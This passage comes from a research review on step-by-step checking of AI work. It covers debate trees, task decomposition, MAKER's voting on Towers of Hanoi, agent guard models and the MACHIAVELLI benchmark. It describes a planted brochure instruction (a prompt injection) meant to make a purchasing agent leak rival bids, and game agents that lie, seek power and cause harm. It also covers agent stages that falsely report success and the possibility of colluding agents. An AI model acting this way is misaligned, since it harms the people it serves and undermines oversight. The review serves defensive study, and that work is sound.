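3. Another expert adds quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who have not read the review each see one step. Some estimate how likely the main claim is if all the subclaims are true. Others estimate how likely a subclaim is, given its quotations.
5. The claim counts as true only if every step passes.

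At least four people judged each step. Ought reports 2,722 judgements but not how many people gave them. For comparison, other judges saw the claim either with no evidence or with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
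| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judging by steps did provide some information, since rejecting everything would have been right about half the time. But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances low, and the results depend heavily on them. With the median judgement for each step and a pass mark of 75 per cent, only 55 per cent of the verdicts on split claims were correct. The results also do not establish that splitting claims into subclaims was better than showing the quotations directly.

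Under the pass mark used for the last row of the table, nearly any judge could fail a step by giving it less than a 23 per cent chance of being true. Averaging the judgements worked badly because people tended to believe what they read. The mean judgement was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when an expert had invented the claim to be false.

A veto rejects a larger share of true claims as arguments get longer. These trees had 4.2 steps on average, and 42 per cent of the true claims survived. If steps fail independently, each step of a true claim passed about 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, fewer than 2 in 100 true claims with 20 steps would survive.

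To study the mistakes, Ought used a middling pass mark, at which 9 claims were wrongly accepted and 12 wrongly rejected. In 8 of the 9 false acceptances, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim, for example, was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political, that the reviewer discussed its politics, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the reviewer wanted the politics to spread, and in fact the reviewer wanted to spread the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation could not show that evidence was missing.

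Other claims failed because the necessary context would not fit in the 200 characters allowed. Two quotations called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were in high school. The full review made clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered across remarks that nobody could condense enough.

A related problem affected true claims. A critic can make it clear that a film is good by describing its scenes, without ever stating that judgment in a single sentence. Indirect evidence of this kind contributed to 6 of the 12 false rejections, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8.

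Ought concluded that judging by steps can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. It proposed simpler steps, larger trees and rebuttals in the form of claims, but had not yet tested any of these. It also cautioned that its own employees wrote the claims, with instructions to pick ones that suited small trees, and that many judges saw several steps of the same tree. Ought did discard judgements when people said this had influenced them.

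Under a veto, simpler steps and larger trees would help only if simplifying a step made judges agree much more often.

### Repairing programs in pieces

People do much better when they can see all the parts of a task. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 contest problems. Eleven were experts, including six medallists at national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium problems on a practice site but rarely hard ones. The 30 programmers worked a total of 177 hours.

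Before a repair, a model could split the program into short functions, each with a description of its subtask. To find out which splits help, Wen and colleagues measured the "assistive value" of a split program:

$$\eta = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_t)\,dt$$

Here *A*ₜ is the program after a person has worked on it for time *t*, and eval is the share of tests it passes. Better repairs and faster ones both raise the value. Suppose a program passes 40 per cent of its tests until someone fixes it completely. If the fix comes 20 minutes into an hour, the value is 20 × 0.4 + 40 × 1 = 48. If it comes after 50 minutes, the value is 30.

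They then showed GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse splits, with the programmers' comments, and had it criticise, revise and rank new ones. Non-experts fully repaired 63.3 per cent of the programs with the resulting splits and 30.0 per cent without them, so the "33.3% more problems" in the abstract is a gain in percentage points. Experts repaired 90 per cent with the splits and 56.7 per cent without. The splits also cut the time non-experts needed to reach the same average share of passed tests from 40 minutes to 12. They helped little on easy problems.

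People could not tell in advance which splits would help them. When asked to choose between two splits without using them, they picked the more useful one 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, when given the examples, did so 78.1 per cent of the time. An organisation that wants reviewers to work from pieces should therefore time them on real cases rather than ask which layout they prefer.

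These results do not contradict Ought's, because each programmer had the whole program, the problem statement and sample tests. Splitting organised this context without removing any of it. The researchers also rejected any split that changed the program's outputs on the tests, so they checked the splitting against the whole task. A purchase or a hiring process has no such test. Wen and colleagues did not study subtle, misleading errors, which matter most if a system has an incentive to hide them.

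The paper's findings about models are now out of date. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own programs from 10.2 to 42.9 per cent on one benchmark, but later models are much stronger to begin with. By 2026, the harder question was whether people still contribute anything.

### Sending only the uncertain pieces to people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of a mixed set of questions correctly, while the majority answer of lay participants was correct on 49.9 per cent. Because people could still help where the model was unsure, the model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and flagged those on which its confidence was below 0.8. People answered the flagged subtasks, and the model combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

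The researchers tried this with 59 people on questions where the model had low confidence, 122 of them in the test set. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that need a web search, 25 on reading long passages and 18 on a set of very hard academic questions, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. With eight sets of about 15 questions each, one question can change a set's score by several points. Overall, the paper's breakdown gives 26 per cent correct with delegation and 28 per cent without. Human answers probably contributed little to the gain on long passages, since the model flagged only 0.5 per cent of the subtasks there.

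Delegation did not help participants spot deception. They had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about the assistant's behaviour. Something similar could happen with the council's ban on forced labour. If the system splits "examine the labour evidence" into checking whether the certificate is in date, the address matches and the file is complete, people can answer every part correctly without anyone considering how the factory treats its workers.

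Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to fix this. Their model first states the overall objective and explains how each subtask serves it. It then answers each subtask several times and uses the agreement between its answers to measure its confidence. The person can edit the confident answers and answers the other subtasks. The model then splits the remaining work into further subtasks or drafts a final response for the person to review. The study used 3,957 questions in eight sets. Its 416 raters also answered questions alone or with a list of candidate answers.

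Majority verdicts improved slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent correct, but people became worse at catching the model's mistakes. On questions that Gemini, the model that did the splitting, got wrong when tested separately, unaided groups of three were right 36.2 per cent of the time, while groups who worked through its subtasks were right only 21.8 per cent of the time. In 1,000 questions, Gemini would make about 366 errors, of which unaided groups would correct roughly 132 and assisted groups roughly 80.

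The likely reason is that the model left people little to do. In a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, and 86.5 per cent of sessions had no blanks, so raters mostly reviewed a chain of the model's judgements. In one case, they had to choose between two replies to a worried user. The subtasks were to pick the more empathetic reply and then the better one overall, and the model had already entered the same reply for both. All three raters chose that reply, although all three unaided raters had chosen the other.

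Splitting a task can also produce wrong answers to a question that the model can answer alone. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a chain of birth years when it worked alone. When it split the question into subtasks for three raters, the subtasks gave each rater a different starting point, and each named a different wrong director.

These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. They also tested each form of help with only one model. Still, the pattern fits the number of answers the model filled in. It suggests collecting the person's own judgement before showing the model's, which the researchers list as a possibility for future work.

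They say it is still unclear which tasks can be usefully split and how to preserve the purpose of a check when a task is split. The evidence is mixed even for factual questions with separable parts, which seem safe to split. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 10 points on web-search questions, but Shi and colleagues found a drop from 80.4 to 76.7 per cent on questions from the same benchmark. The model that helped Shi and colleagues' raters had no web access, which may explain the difference.

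### Judgements about values and safety

Most of this evidence concerns facts, such as what a review says, whether a program passes its tests, or who directed a film. Only Shi and colleagues included substantial sets on values, fairness and unsafe actions, and none of the studies asked people to apply an environmental criterion.

The fairness questions, drawn from legislation and medical sources, concern when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On 58 test questions, unaided groups of participants were right 37.9 per cent of the time, and those with subtasks were right 72.4 per cent of the time. Gemini alone also scored 72.4 per cent, so participants may have improved mainly by adopting its answers. When the task was to choose the reply a user had preferred, accuracy changed little, from 46.1 per cent without subtasks to 44.7 per cent with them.

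The safety questions come closest to a step check that blocks an action, because people had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Unaided groups approved 10.3 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, and groups with subtasks approved 15.1 per cent. The groups with subtasks also refused fewer safe plans, which a council worried mainly about delays might consider an improvement. Some of the official answers are open to dispute, such as the one that a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

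## Experiments with models that solve tasks in parts

In these experiments, researchers tested whether models solved a puzzle correctly or wrote a good summary, but never whether a step was fair, honest or low in emissions. Correctness is easier to check than most ethical criteria, since a puzzle has a right answer but a dispute about how to treat a bidder may not have one. The results are therefore probably close to the best that can be expected for criteria such as fairness or consent.

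### Learning from assembled answers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge directly, such as designing a city's transit system. The experiment is now history, because it used small models that could only solve puzzles, but much later work builds on the training loop. Four processes run side by side:

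1. A person takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model one at a time, and writes an answer based on its replies. The system records every decision.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the replies.
3. The imitator takes the person's place on many new questions, while the current model still answers the subquestions.
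4. The current model learns to give the assembled answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns those answers. The person (or the imitator) can then answer slightly harder questions with the model's help, and the model learns those answers too.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. The model had to follow a shuffle repeated up to 63 times, work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of the group a point belongs to. If the question is where card 5 ends up after eight identical shuffles, the first subquestion is where it is after four. If the answer is position 12, the second is where a card at position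 12 ends up after four more. A model that is reliable at four shuffles can therefore produce its own training examples for eight.

The model learned all five tasks and was at most modestly slower to learn them than a model trained on the correct answers. For each task, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split and combine questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Computation per question roughly doubled, because producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. Assembling each answer took 3 to 10 calls to each of the two models, and the model then trained on that answer about 10 times.

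A hand-written program split the tasks, and no person took part. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The program could also look up basic facts and use them to test the replies, which a person often can't do. In the network task, for example, it asked for the first point on the route and then looked up whether that point was next to the start. If not, it returned a question mark instead of an answer.

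The last stage of the loop is a problem for anyone who wants to check steps, because the trained model answers in one go. Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not follow the procedure used to train it. Once the model is in use, there may be no steps left to check, so any ethical check on the steps would have to happen during training. They hope that values will carry over in the same way as skills. For example, a person comparing two transit designs has to weigh cost against usefulness when combining the subanswers. The model would learn those judgements along with the rest, though the five puzzles involved none of this kind.

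### Summaries of whole books

Wu and colleagues tested splitting on a task that people do care about, summarising novels. Their GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the researchers had to feed in each book piece by piece. This experiment is also dated, because many current models can read a whole novel at once.

The task tree was fixed. The model shortened each chunk of the book to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. A program then joined several summaries, typically 10 to 13 at the first level, and the model summarised those, until one summary of the book remained. For books of hundreds of thousands of words, this took three rounds of combining. Each task also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, for context.

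People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned from both. They judged each summary only against the text the model was given. If a chapter summary named the wrong murderer, a summary built from it that repeated the mistake still counted as good. This meant that people did not have to read whole books, which would have made the same training data cost more than 50 times as much per example.

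For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 per cent got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same ratings but were much better on average. Ratings were also significantly lower for whole books than for any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from level to level.

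Some of the loss came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person comparing two summaries of the passage could easily have made the same mistake.

Other losses occurred without any faulty step. The summaries often read like lists of loosely connected events. Wu and colleagues also describe a book in which small details gradually build up love or resentment. Each chapter summary can reasonably omit these details as too minor, and the book's main theme then disappears. The same could happen if the council's system summarised 300 emails from a laptop supplier, each slightly evasive about the supplier's factories. No single email would deserve a mention, so the official who read the final summary would not learn that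 the supplier had avoided the subject for months.

A model trained on just the first branch of the tree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. In theory, more training at the top of the tree should have helped, because people judge the summary of the whole book only there.

### How a model learns to score steps

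In the book experiment, feedback applied to one summary at a time. Research on mathematics applied it to much smaller units, down to single lines of reasoning. This approach, called process supervision, needs a model that scores each line, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one for *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023.

1. A model writes many solutions to mathematics problems, with one step per line.
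2. People mark each step as right, wrong or neutral, and stop at the first mistake.
3. A second model learns to predict these marks, so that for a new solution it gives each step a probability of being right.
4. The product of the probabilities is the score of the whole solution.

If four steps get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97, the solution scores 0.56, and the third step is the most likely to be wrong. With outcome supervision, the second model learns only from whether the final answer was right. This takes much less work, because a program can compare the answer with the key, but a solution in which two mistakes cancel out also counts as correct.

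Two studies seem to conflict on whether feedback on each step works better than feedback on the final answer alone. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both methods on school-level word problems in 2022 and found similar rates of wrong final answers. Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems, a stronger model and about 800,000 marked steps. They generated 1,860 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of the problems with the step-trained scorer and 72.4 per cent with the outcome-trained scorer. The differences in difficulty and amount of feedback may explain much of the conflict.

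Another result from Uesato and colleagues matters more for step checks. Outcome supervision alone left more mistakes in the reasoning, although final answers were about equally good. Getting the steps right required either feedback on the steps or a scoring model that had learned to behave as if it had such feedback. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4 per cent of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14.0 per cent for the best earlier system. A whole-task check would have missed this difference because it would have passed all of those solutions. The council therefore has to check the steps if it cares how its purchasing system reaches a decision as well as which laptops arrive.

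Steps in mathematics can be right or wrong, but the subtasks that an agent invents for itself have no answer key. Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how useful step scores are for such subtasks. They trained agents with different kinds of subtask scores, including scores from rubrics that the agents wrote for their own subtasks, and measured how often the whole task succeeded. They used two settings, a game about crafting objects and a text-based world where several agents share resources.

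| Source of the subtask scores in training | Crafting game | Shared text world |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from a program or a model judge | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubrics from an agent with no training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubrics from an agent with such training | 74.8% | 60.3% |

Without training, detailed rubric scores helped a little in one environment and not at all in the other. To train the rubrics, Lyu and colleagues ran the same subtask several times from the same starting point and had a program or a model judge decide which runs succeeded. For every pair of a successful and a failed run, the penalty was

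$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_{\text{success}} + s_{\text{failure}})$$

where *s* is the rubric score and δ is the margin by which the success should win. With a margin of 0.1, a rubric that gives the success 0.9 and the failure 0.5 has no penalty. A rubric that gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.8 has a penalty of 0.3.

Adding a reward merely for a wide spread of rubric scores reduced success in the crafting game to 65.8 per cent. A wide spread doesn't help if failures get the high scores. Using one general rubric for every subtask gave 67.8 per cent success, compared with 72.3 per cent for untrained rubrics written for each subtask. This result counts against relying on a few general criteria to cover an unpredictable agent.

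These figures measure how useful the scores were in training, not the error rate of a single score. They suggest that scores become useful only when someone ties them to verified outcomes. A council can find out whether an order arrived, but it would have much more trouble finding out, for thousands of past cases, whether each rejected supplier was treated fairly.

### A million moves without an error

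A model that is accurate on each step can still fail a task with very many steps where any mistake means failure. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER for such tasks and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time and never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models of 2025 usually managed five or six disks in a single attempt and failed almost completely beyond that.

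MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which is a fresh call to a language model. The agent receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which becomes the starting point for the next agent. No agent sees the rest of the history, so a long record cannot confuse it.

For each move, the system keeps asking for answers until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The probability that the vote picks the right move is then

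$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and the probability of finishing *s* moves without any error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With 99.9 per cent accuracy per answer, the results for 20 disks are as follows.

| Required lead | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| *k* = 1 (no real vote) | Less than 1 in 10^455 |
| *k* = 2 | 35% |
| *k* = 3 | 99.9% |

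Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini and set *k* = 3, the smallest lead that gave the model at least a 95 per cent chance of success. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy, a task of a billion moves would need *k* = 4. Less accurate models need more votes, but the number stays manageable. A model with 90 per cent accuracy would need *k* = 8 for the 20-disk puzzle.

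Before counting votes, the system also discards as suspect any answer that is in the wrong format or reaches 750 tokens, and asks again. Roughly 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around 0.1 per cent of shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average accuracy. The main benefit was fewer errors that occur together. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. When Meyerson and colleagues kept the long answers and used a program to repair bad formatting, this happened on many more moves.

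MAKER then solved the whole puzzle without error. It used more than three million model calls, since every move needed at least three votes. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had earlier tested 10,000 random moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. So a sample of about 1 per cent of the moves did not reveal the few on which errors clustered. An auditor who samples the steps of a long purchase could miss the difficult ones in the same way.

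The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out, and nobody had to decide how to split the task. The strategy determined one right answer for every move, and a program could recognise identical answers by comparing the text. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a long task reliably. In preliminary experiments, they let agents propose how to split a task and had other agents vote on the proposals, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

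Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than the most common wrong one. Suppose a supplier sends a convincing but worthless labour certificate, and the model rejects it in 40 per cent of its answers. With *k* = 3, the vote rejects it only 23 per cent of the time, and with *k* = 8 less than 4 per cent. Voting on a moral question also makes the wrong verdict more likely if the model already gives it more often than the right one, and the result will look more certain than a single answer.

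The expected cost is also lowest when each step is as small as possible. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, the expected cost would rise more than 10,000-fold, because hardly any two agents would produce the same sequence and votes would not accumulate for any one answer. Mai and colleagues, by contrast, recommended larger subtasks so that a judge could see how the parts fit together. Following MAKER therefore makes each step reliable but leaves more of the important decisions to how the task is split and the results are recombined.

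Meyerson and colleagues claim that this kind of splitting also makes AI safer. If each agent has a narrow task and sees little of the world, people can more easily isolate, audit and control it. If several agents work independently on each step, they have less opportunity to collude. If small models can handle the steps, there is less need for powerful ones that might cause harm.

The experiment did not test any of this. No agent had a reason to cheat, no auditor looked for a planted fault, and the only measure of success was whether the moves were correct. The claim about collusion is plausible for a single misbehaving agent, because it would have to win the vote against the others without talking to them. But all the agents in the experiment were calls to the same model with the same instructions, apart from the position of the disks. A flaw in that model could make them all choose the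 same harmful action without communicating. Giving each agent a narrow view also creates a safety risk, because an agent that sees only its own laptop order cannot detect that the total has passed the emissions cap.

### Agents that create their own subtasks

Most real tasks do not come with a list of steps. Three systems from 2026 let an agent decide how to split a task while working on it, but they handle the subtask answers very differently.

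*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions about very long documents, such as how many of 1,772 entries belong to a certain category. The agent looks at the document and writes a short program that launches subagents, each responsible for one entry or a group of entries. Every subagent has its own files and tools and can launch further subagents, up to a default limit of three levels. The subagents work in parallel without communicating and write their answers to a shared file, and the program combines the answers.

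Using GPT-5 throughout, this design scored 81.4 per cent on 199 questions, compared with 71.8 per cent for a single coding agent using the same model in earlier work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 4.2 to 14.8 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, the design scored 89.8 per cent. The single coding agent had mostly searched for text patterns, while the subagents could read the entries. Lumer and colleagues did not measure the cost of the subagents. Their paper is also inconsistent about how often splitting occurred, since it reports in one passage that every run launched subagents and in another that a few runs answered directly.

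Lumer and colleagues describe only one check on a subtask, in which the subagent can compare a pattern search with its own reading. The parent agent receives the combined output without the reasoning behind it. This may be why scores were among the lowest on questions with numerical answers, at 69.3 per cent. If subagents classify each of 1,772 entries with 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance that all are right is only 17 per cent. Lumer and colleagues point out that the scoring method also lowers the result, because an answer that is off by one gets only 0.75 points.

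*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the available tools to guide how an agent splits a task. It arranges 457 tools from nine simulated apps in a hierarchy, from broad functions such as shopping down to individual operations such as placing an order. The agent explores only the branches it needs and divides the task into stages that match them. It splits stages further until it judges each one simple enough to carry out directly.

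The same agent judges whether a stage has succeeded, based on the results the tools return. If a stage reports that it is complete, the next one can start automatically. The parent checks a stage when it fails, is uncertain or needs review, and makes its own assessment once all the stages have ended. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a stage that wrongly reports success can pass its result to several others before the parent checks it.

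TaReD, which splits tasks recursively, completed 69.3 per cent of a set of difficult tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, while three other methods completed between 29.3 and 51.3 per cent with the same model. The recursion was not the main reason for this difference. When Mao and colleagues kept the recursion but gave the agent a flat list of tools chosen in advance, it completed 51.3 per cent, the same as ReAct, which works through a task in a single sequence without splitting it. In 12 per cent of the tasks, there was strong evidence that such a list had left out a tool the agent needed.

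If an agent divides a task according to the tools it has, it is unlikely to create a subtask that checks for forced labour unless it has a tool for searching factory records. Adding such a tool might lead it to create one, although Mao and colleagues did not test anything like this.

Lyu and colleagues train the agent to split tasks. Besides the rubric scores, their system rewards each delegation according to how much of the work it covers. If the finished task tree has ten end points and one delegation led to four of them, its reward is 0.4 if the whole task succeeds and zero if it fails. In the shared text world, adding this reward raised the success rate from 60.3 to 65.1 per cent, and on the hardest tasks from 5.4 to 22.9 per cent. In the crafting game, where subtasks depend on each other less, it made no clear difference.

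The full system beat the earlier training method of Gandhi and colleagues by 5.4 points in the crafting game and 13.1 points in the text world. The text-world score rose another 2.4 points when the trained agent attempted each subtask twice and kept the attempt with the higher rubric score. All these results come from one small model with 4 billion parameters in two artificial environments. The reward for delegation gives full credit to a split that succeeds, even if it does so by ethically objectionable means.

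### Progress on the parts and success on the whole

All three systems had higher reported success rates, but a system can do well on many parts of a task and still fail the task. In Mao and colleagues' results, for example, Plan-and-Solve, a method that writes a complete plan and then carries it out, passed an average of about 61 per cent of the checks on each task but completed only 29.3 per cent of the tasks.

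Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *MAC-Bench*, using 48 business and software tasks with parts designed to depend on each other. Each task has 3 to 10 substantial branches of work. An automatic check measures the share of a task's goals that the agents met. A second check determines whether the agents met every goal and left protected records and existing functions intact. The table shows the two systems that made the most progress overall, a single agent and a team called Meta-Team, each with two models.

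| System and model | Average share of goals met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-6 Luna | 17.7% | 2 of 48 |
| Meta-Team, GPT-6 Luna | 22.6% | 3 of 48 |
| Single agent, DeepSeek-Flash | 21.9% | 3 of 48 |
| Meta-Team, DeepSeek-Flash | 23.9% | 2 of 48 |

The configuration that met the largest share of goals did not complete the most tasks. The difference is one task in one run, so it is not evidence that more progress leads to fewer completed tasks. The large gap between the two columns is much less likely to be due to chance. The scores probably understate what current systems can do, because Chen and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and limited each run to two hours.

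Many failures were unfinished work, but in some cases the parts were consistent individually and contradicted each other. In a task about a market, agents working for a system called AOrchestra produced a list of allocations and a list of inspections. Each list was consistent, but 39 of the 48 inspections contradicted the allocations they depended on. A checker who saw only one list would have had no reason to reject it. In another task, Meta-Team gave the bookings and the calendar for 20 volunteers to different agents, and the dates disagreed for 11 of them. The team noticed and corrected some, but 6 were still wrong at the end. Even a check that compares the parts helps only if the agents then finish the repair.

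Chen and colleagues also tested their scoring by taking correct results for 12 tasks and damaging something the agents were supposed to leave alone. In 7 of the 12 cases, the damaged result still met every goal. In one of them, the program had all five requested features, but an existing error message had lost information that other software might rely on. Only the check for protected functions rejected it. A purchasing system could likewise meet every goal on its list while overwriting the records of last year's complaints about a supplier. If the criteria cover only what each subtask should produce, the step checks won't detect the loss.

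## Tests of models that check each action for harm

A model can solve a puzzle without lying to anyone, so researchers needed other ways to test whether models avoid harm while pursuing a goal. They first used text games and later built guard models for agents that use tools.

### Text games with ethical labels

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from 134 text games with more than half a million scenes in total. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a short list. The games award points for goals that a player can often reach fastest by lying, stealing or killing.

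GPT-4 labeled what the player's character does in each scene. The labels cover violations such as deception, theft, physical harm, broken promises and unfairness, as well as effects on other characters' wellbeing and the power the player gains. There is no category for environmental damage. The researchers compared a sample with labels from experts and found that GPT-4's labels matched the experts' more closely than paid crowdworkers' labels did.

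Agents trained only to earn points in games tended to seek power, lie and harm others. Pan and colleagues tried two ways of reducing this behavior. For agents based on language models, they added an instruction to behave morally. For an agent trained on the games, a second model estimated the harm of each available action and lowered the value of the harmful ones before the agent chose. Both methods reduced ethical violations, but the agents usually earned fewer points.

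The second method checks each step, but it penalises harmful actions rather than banning them, so enough points can outweigh the harm, just as a good price could outweigh forced labour in a weighted score. A larger penalty would make this rarer, but it would also increase the effect of every mistake the second model makes.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues built on this in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). They used separate classifiers for different kinds of behaviour to shift an agent's choices during play, without retraining it. This lets people decide how strongly to discourage behaviours such as deception or the pursuit of power.

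An agent that buys laptops writes its own messages and orders instead of choosing from a short list of actions, so a checker has to judge actions that nobody has labelled in advance.

### What a guard model sees and returns

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, published in January, set out the check as a function:

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

Here *a* is the action the agent proposes at step *t*, *H* is the history of earlier actions and their results, *u* is the user's request and *T* is the description of the available tools. The guard outputs its verdict *y* before the action takes effect. In the laptop purchase, the inputs might look like this.

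| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Buy 1,000 laptops under the council's three conditions |
| History | The agent has opened five bids, and one brochure contains a line telling the reader to send its maker the other bidders' prices |
| Tools | Read a file, send a message, place an order |
| Proposed action | Send the brochure's maker a list of prices |

The planted line is a prompt injection, an outsider's instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. Mou and colleagues' guard, TS-Guard, writes a short analysis, then states whether the user's request is malicious and whether an outsider's instruction caused the proposed action. Finally, it rates the action 0 (safe), 0.5 (controversial or potentially unsafe) or 1 (clearly harmful). Here, it should find that the request is not malicious and that the planted line caused the action, and rate the action 1.

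Two later guards use similar inputs but return different verdicts. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, August 2026) labels an action safe or unsafe and identifies the source of the risk. It can also review a finished run and identify the unsafe step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) returns "pass", "hold" or "block".

The most recent model, StepSafe (Gu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), is trained to return "continue", "ask" or "stop". It also gives the relevant rule, the earliest record that supports its verdict and, if the verdict is "ask", the question to ask. Its inputs include an access policy, which sets out what the agent may do. The policy helps with cases such as an email of staff salaries, which may be a leak or a routine report depending on who has permission to receive it.

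### How a step gets its label

Training or testing a guard requires deciding which steps are unsafe. Mou and colleagues collected runs from four existing sets of agent tasks and labelled 2,193 steps for training and 7,188 for testing, using a different rule for each source. In runs that serve a malicious request, a call to a harmful tool counts as unsafe, and every other call counts as potentially unsafe because it may help carry out the request. In runs from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which supply almost three quarters of the test steps, the label depends only on the tool. A call to an ordinary tool is safe, and a call to an attacker's tool is unsafe or potentially unsafe.

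A guard can do well under the second rule by learning to recognise bad tools. TS-Guard was trained on 1,520 steps from other parts of ASB, labelled in the same way. It classified 95.0 per cent of the ASB test steps correctly, compared with 65.8 per cent for the next best model, GPT-4o. Some of that lead may come from this training. Recognising tools would help a council very little, because the same ordering tool can be used to buy acceptable laptops or laptops made with forced labour.

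Zheng and colleagues designed their training data to prevent this shortcut. They had a language model write groups of four runs:

1. The agent meets a risk and takes an unsafe action.
2. With exactly the same history, the agent refuses.
3. With the same history again, the agent recognises the risk and finds a safe way to continue.
4. In an unrelated, harmless task, the agent uses the same set of tools.

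The first three runs differ only from the risky step onwards, so the guard can't use the history or the presence of an attack to determine which is safe. The fourth contains legitimate uses of the same tools. StepGuard was trained on 7,000 examples sampled from this material, half of them safe. When Zheng and colleagues left the harmless runs out of an early stage of training, the F1 score on one set of harmful requests was 69.2, compared with 75.2 when those runs were included.

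Labeling a run "unsafe" does not establish when to intervene, so Gu and colleagues mark three steps in each unsafe run: the first at which the risk is visible, the one that breaks the rules, and the last at which stopping would prevent the harm. For example, these could be the steps at which the purchasing agent copies a rival's price into a draft, addresses the draft to a bidder against the council's rules, and sends it. During training, the guard earns points according to the stage.

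| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The step that breaks the rule, with harm still avoidable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between that step and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

At the draft stage, it is better to ask why the price is there than to stop, because the agent may be writing an internal comparison. Once the agent is about to send the message, asking is as bad as doing nothing.

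A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, chose these points, and a second model checked the labels. People also find it hard to agree on the exact step. Lin and colleagues had two annotators mark the first hazardous step in runs from three benchmarks, after a model had first tried to mark it. The annotators chose the same step in 80 to 88 per cent of cases. An error of one step matters little in an audit, but much more in a check that has to block a message before it goes out.

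### Labels for whole runs

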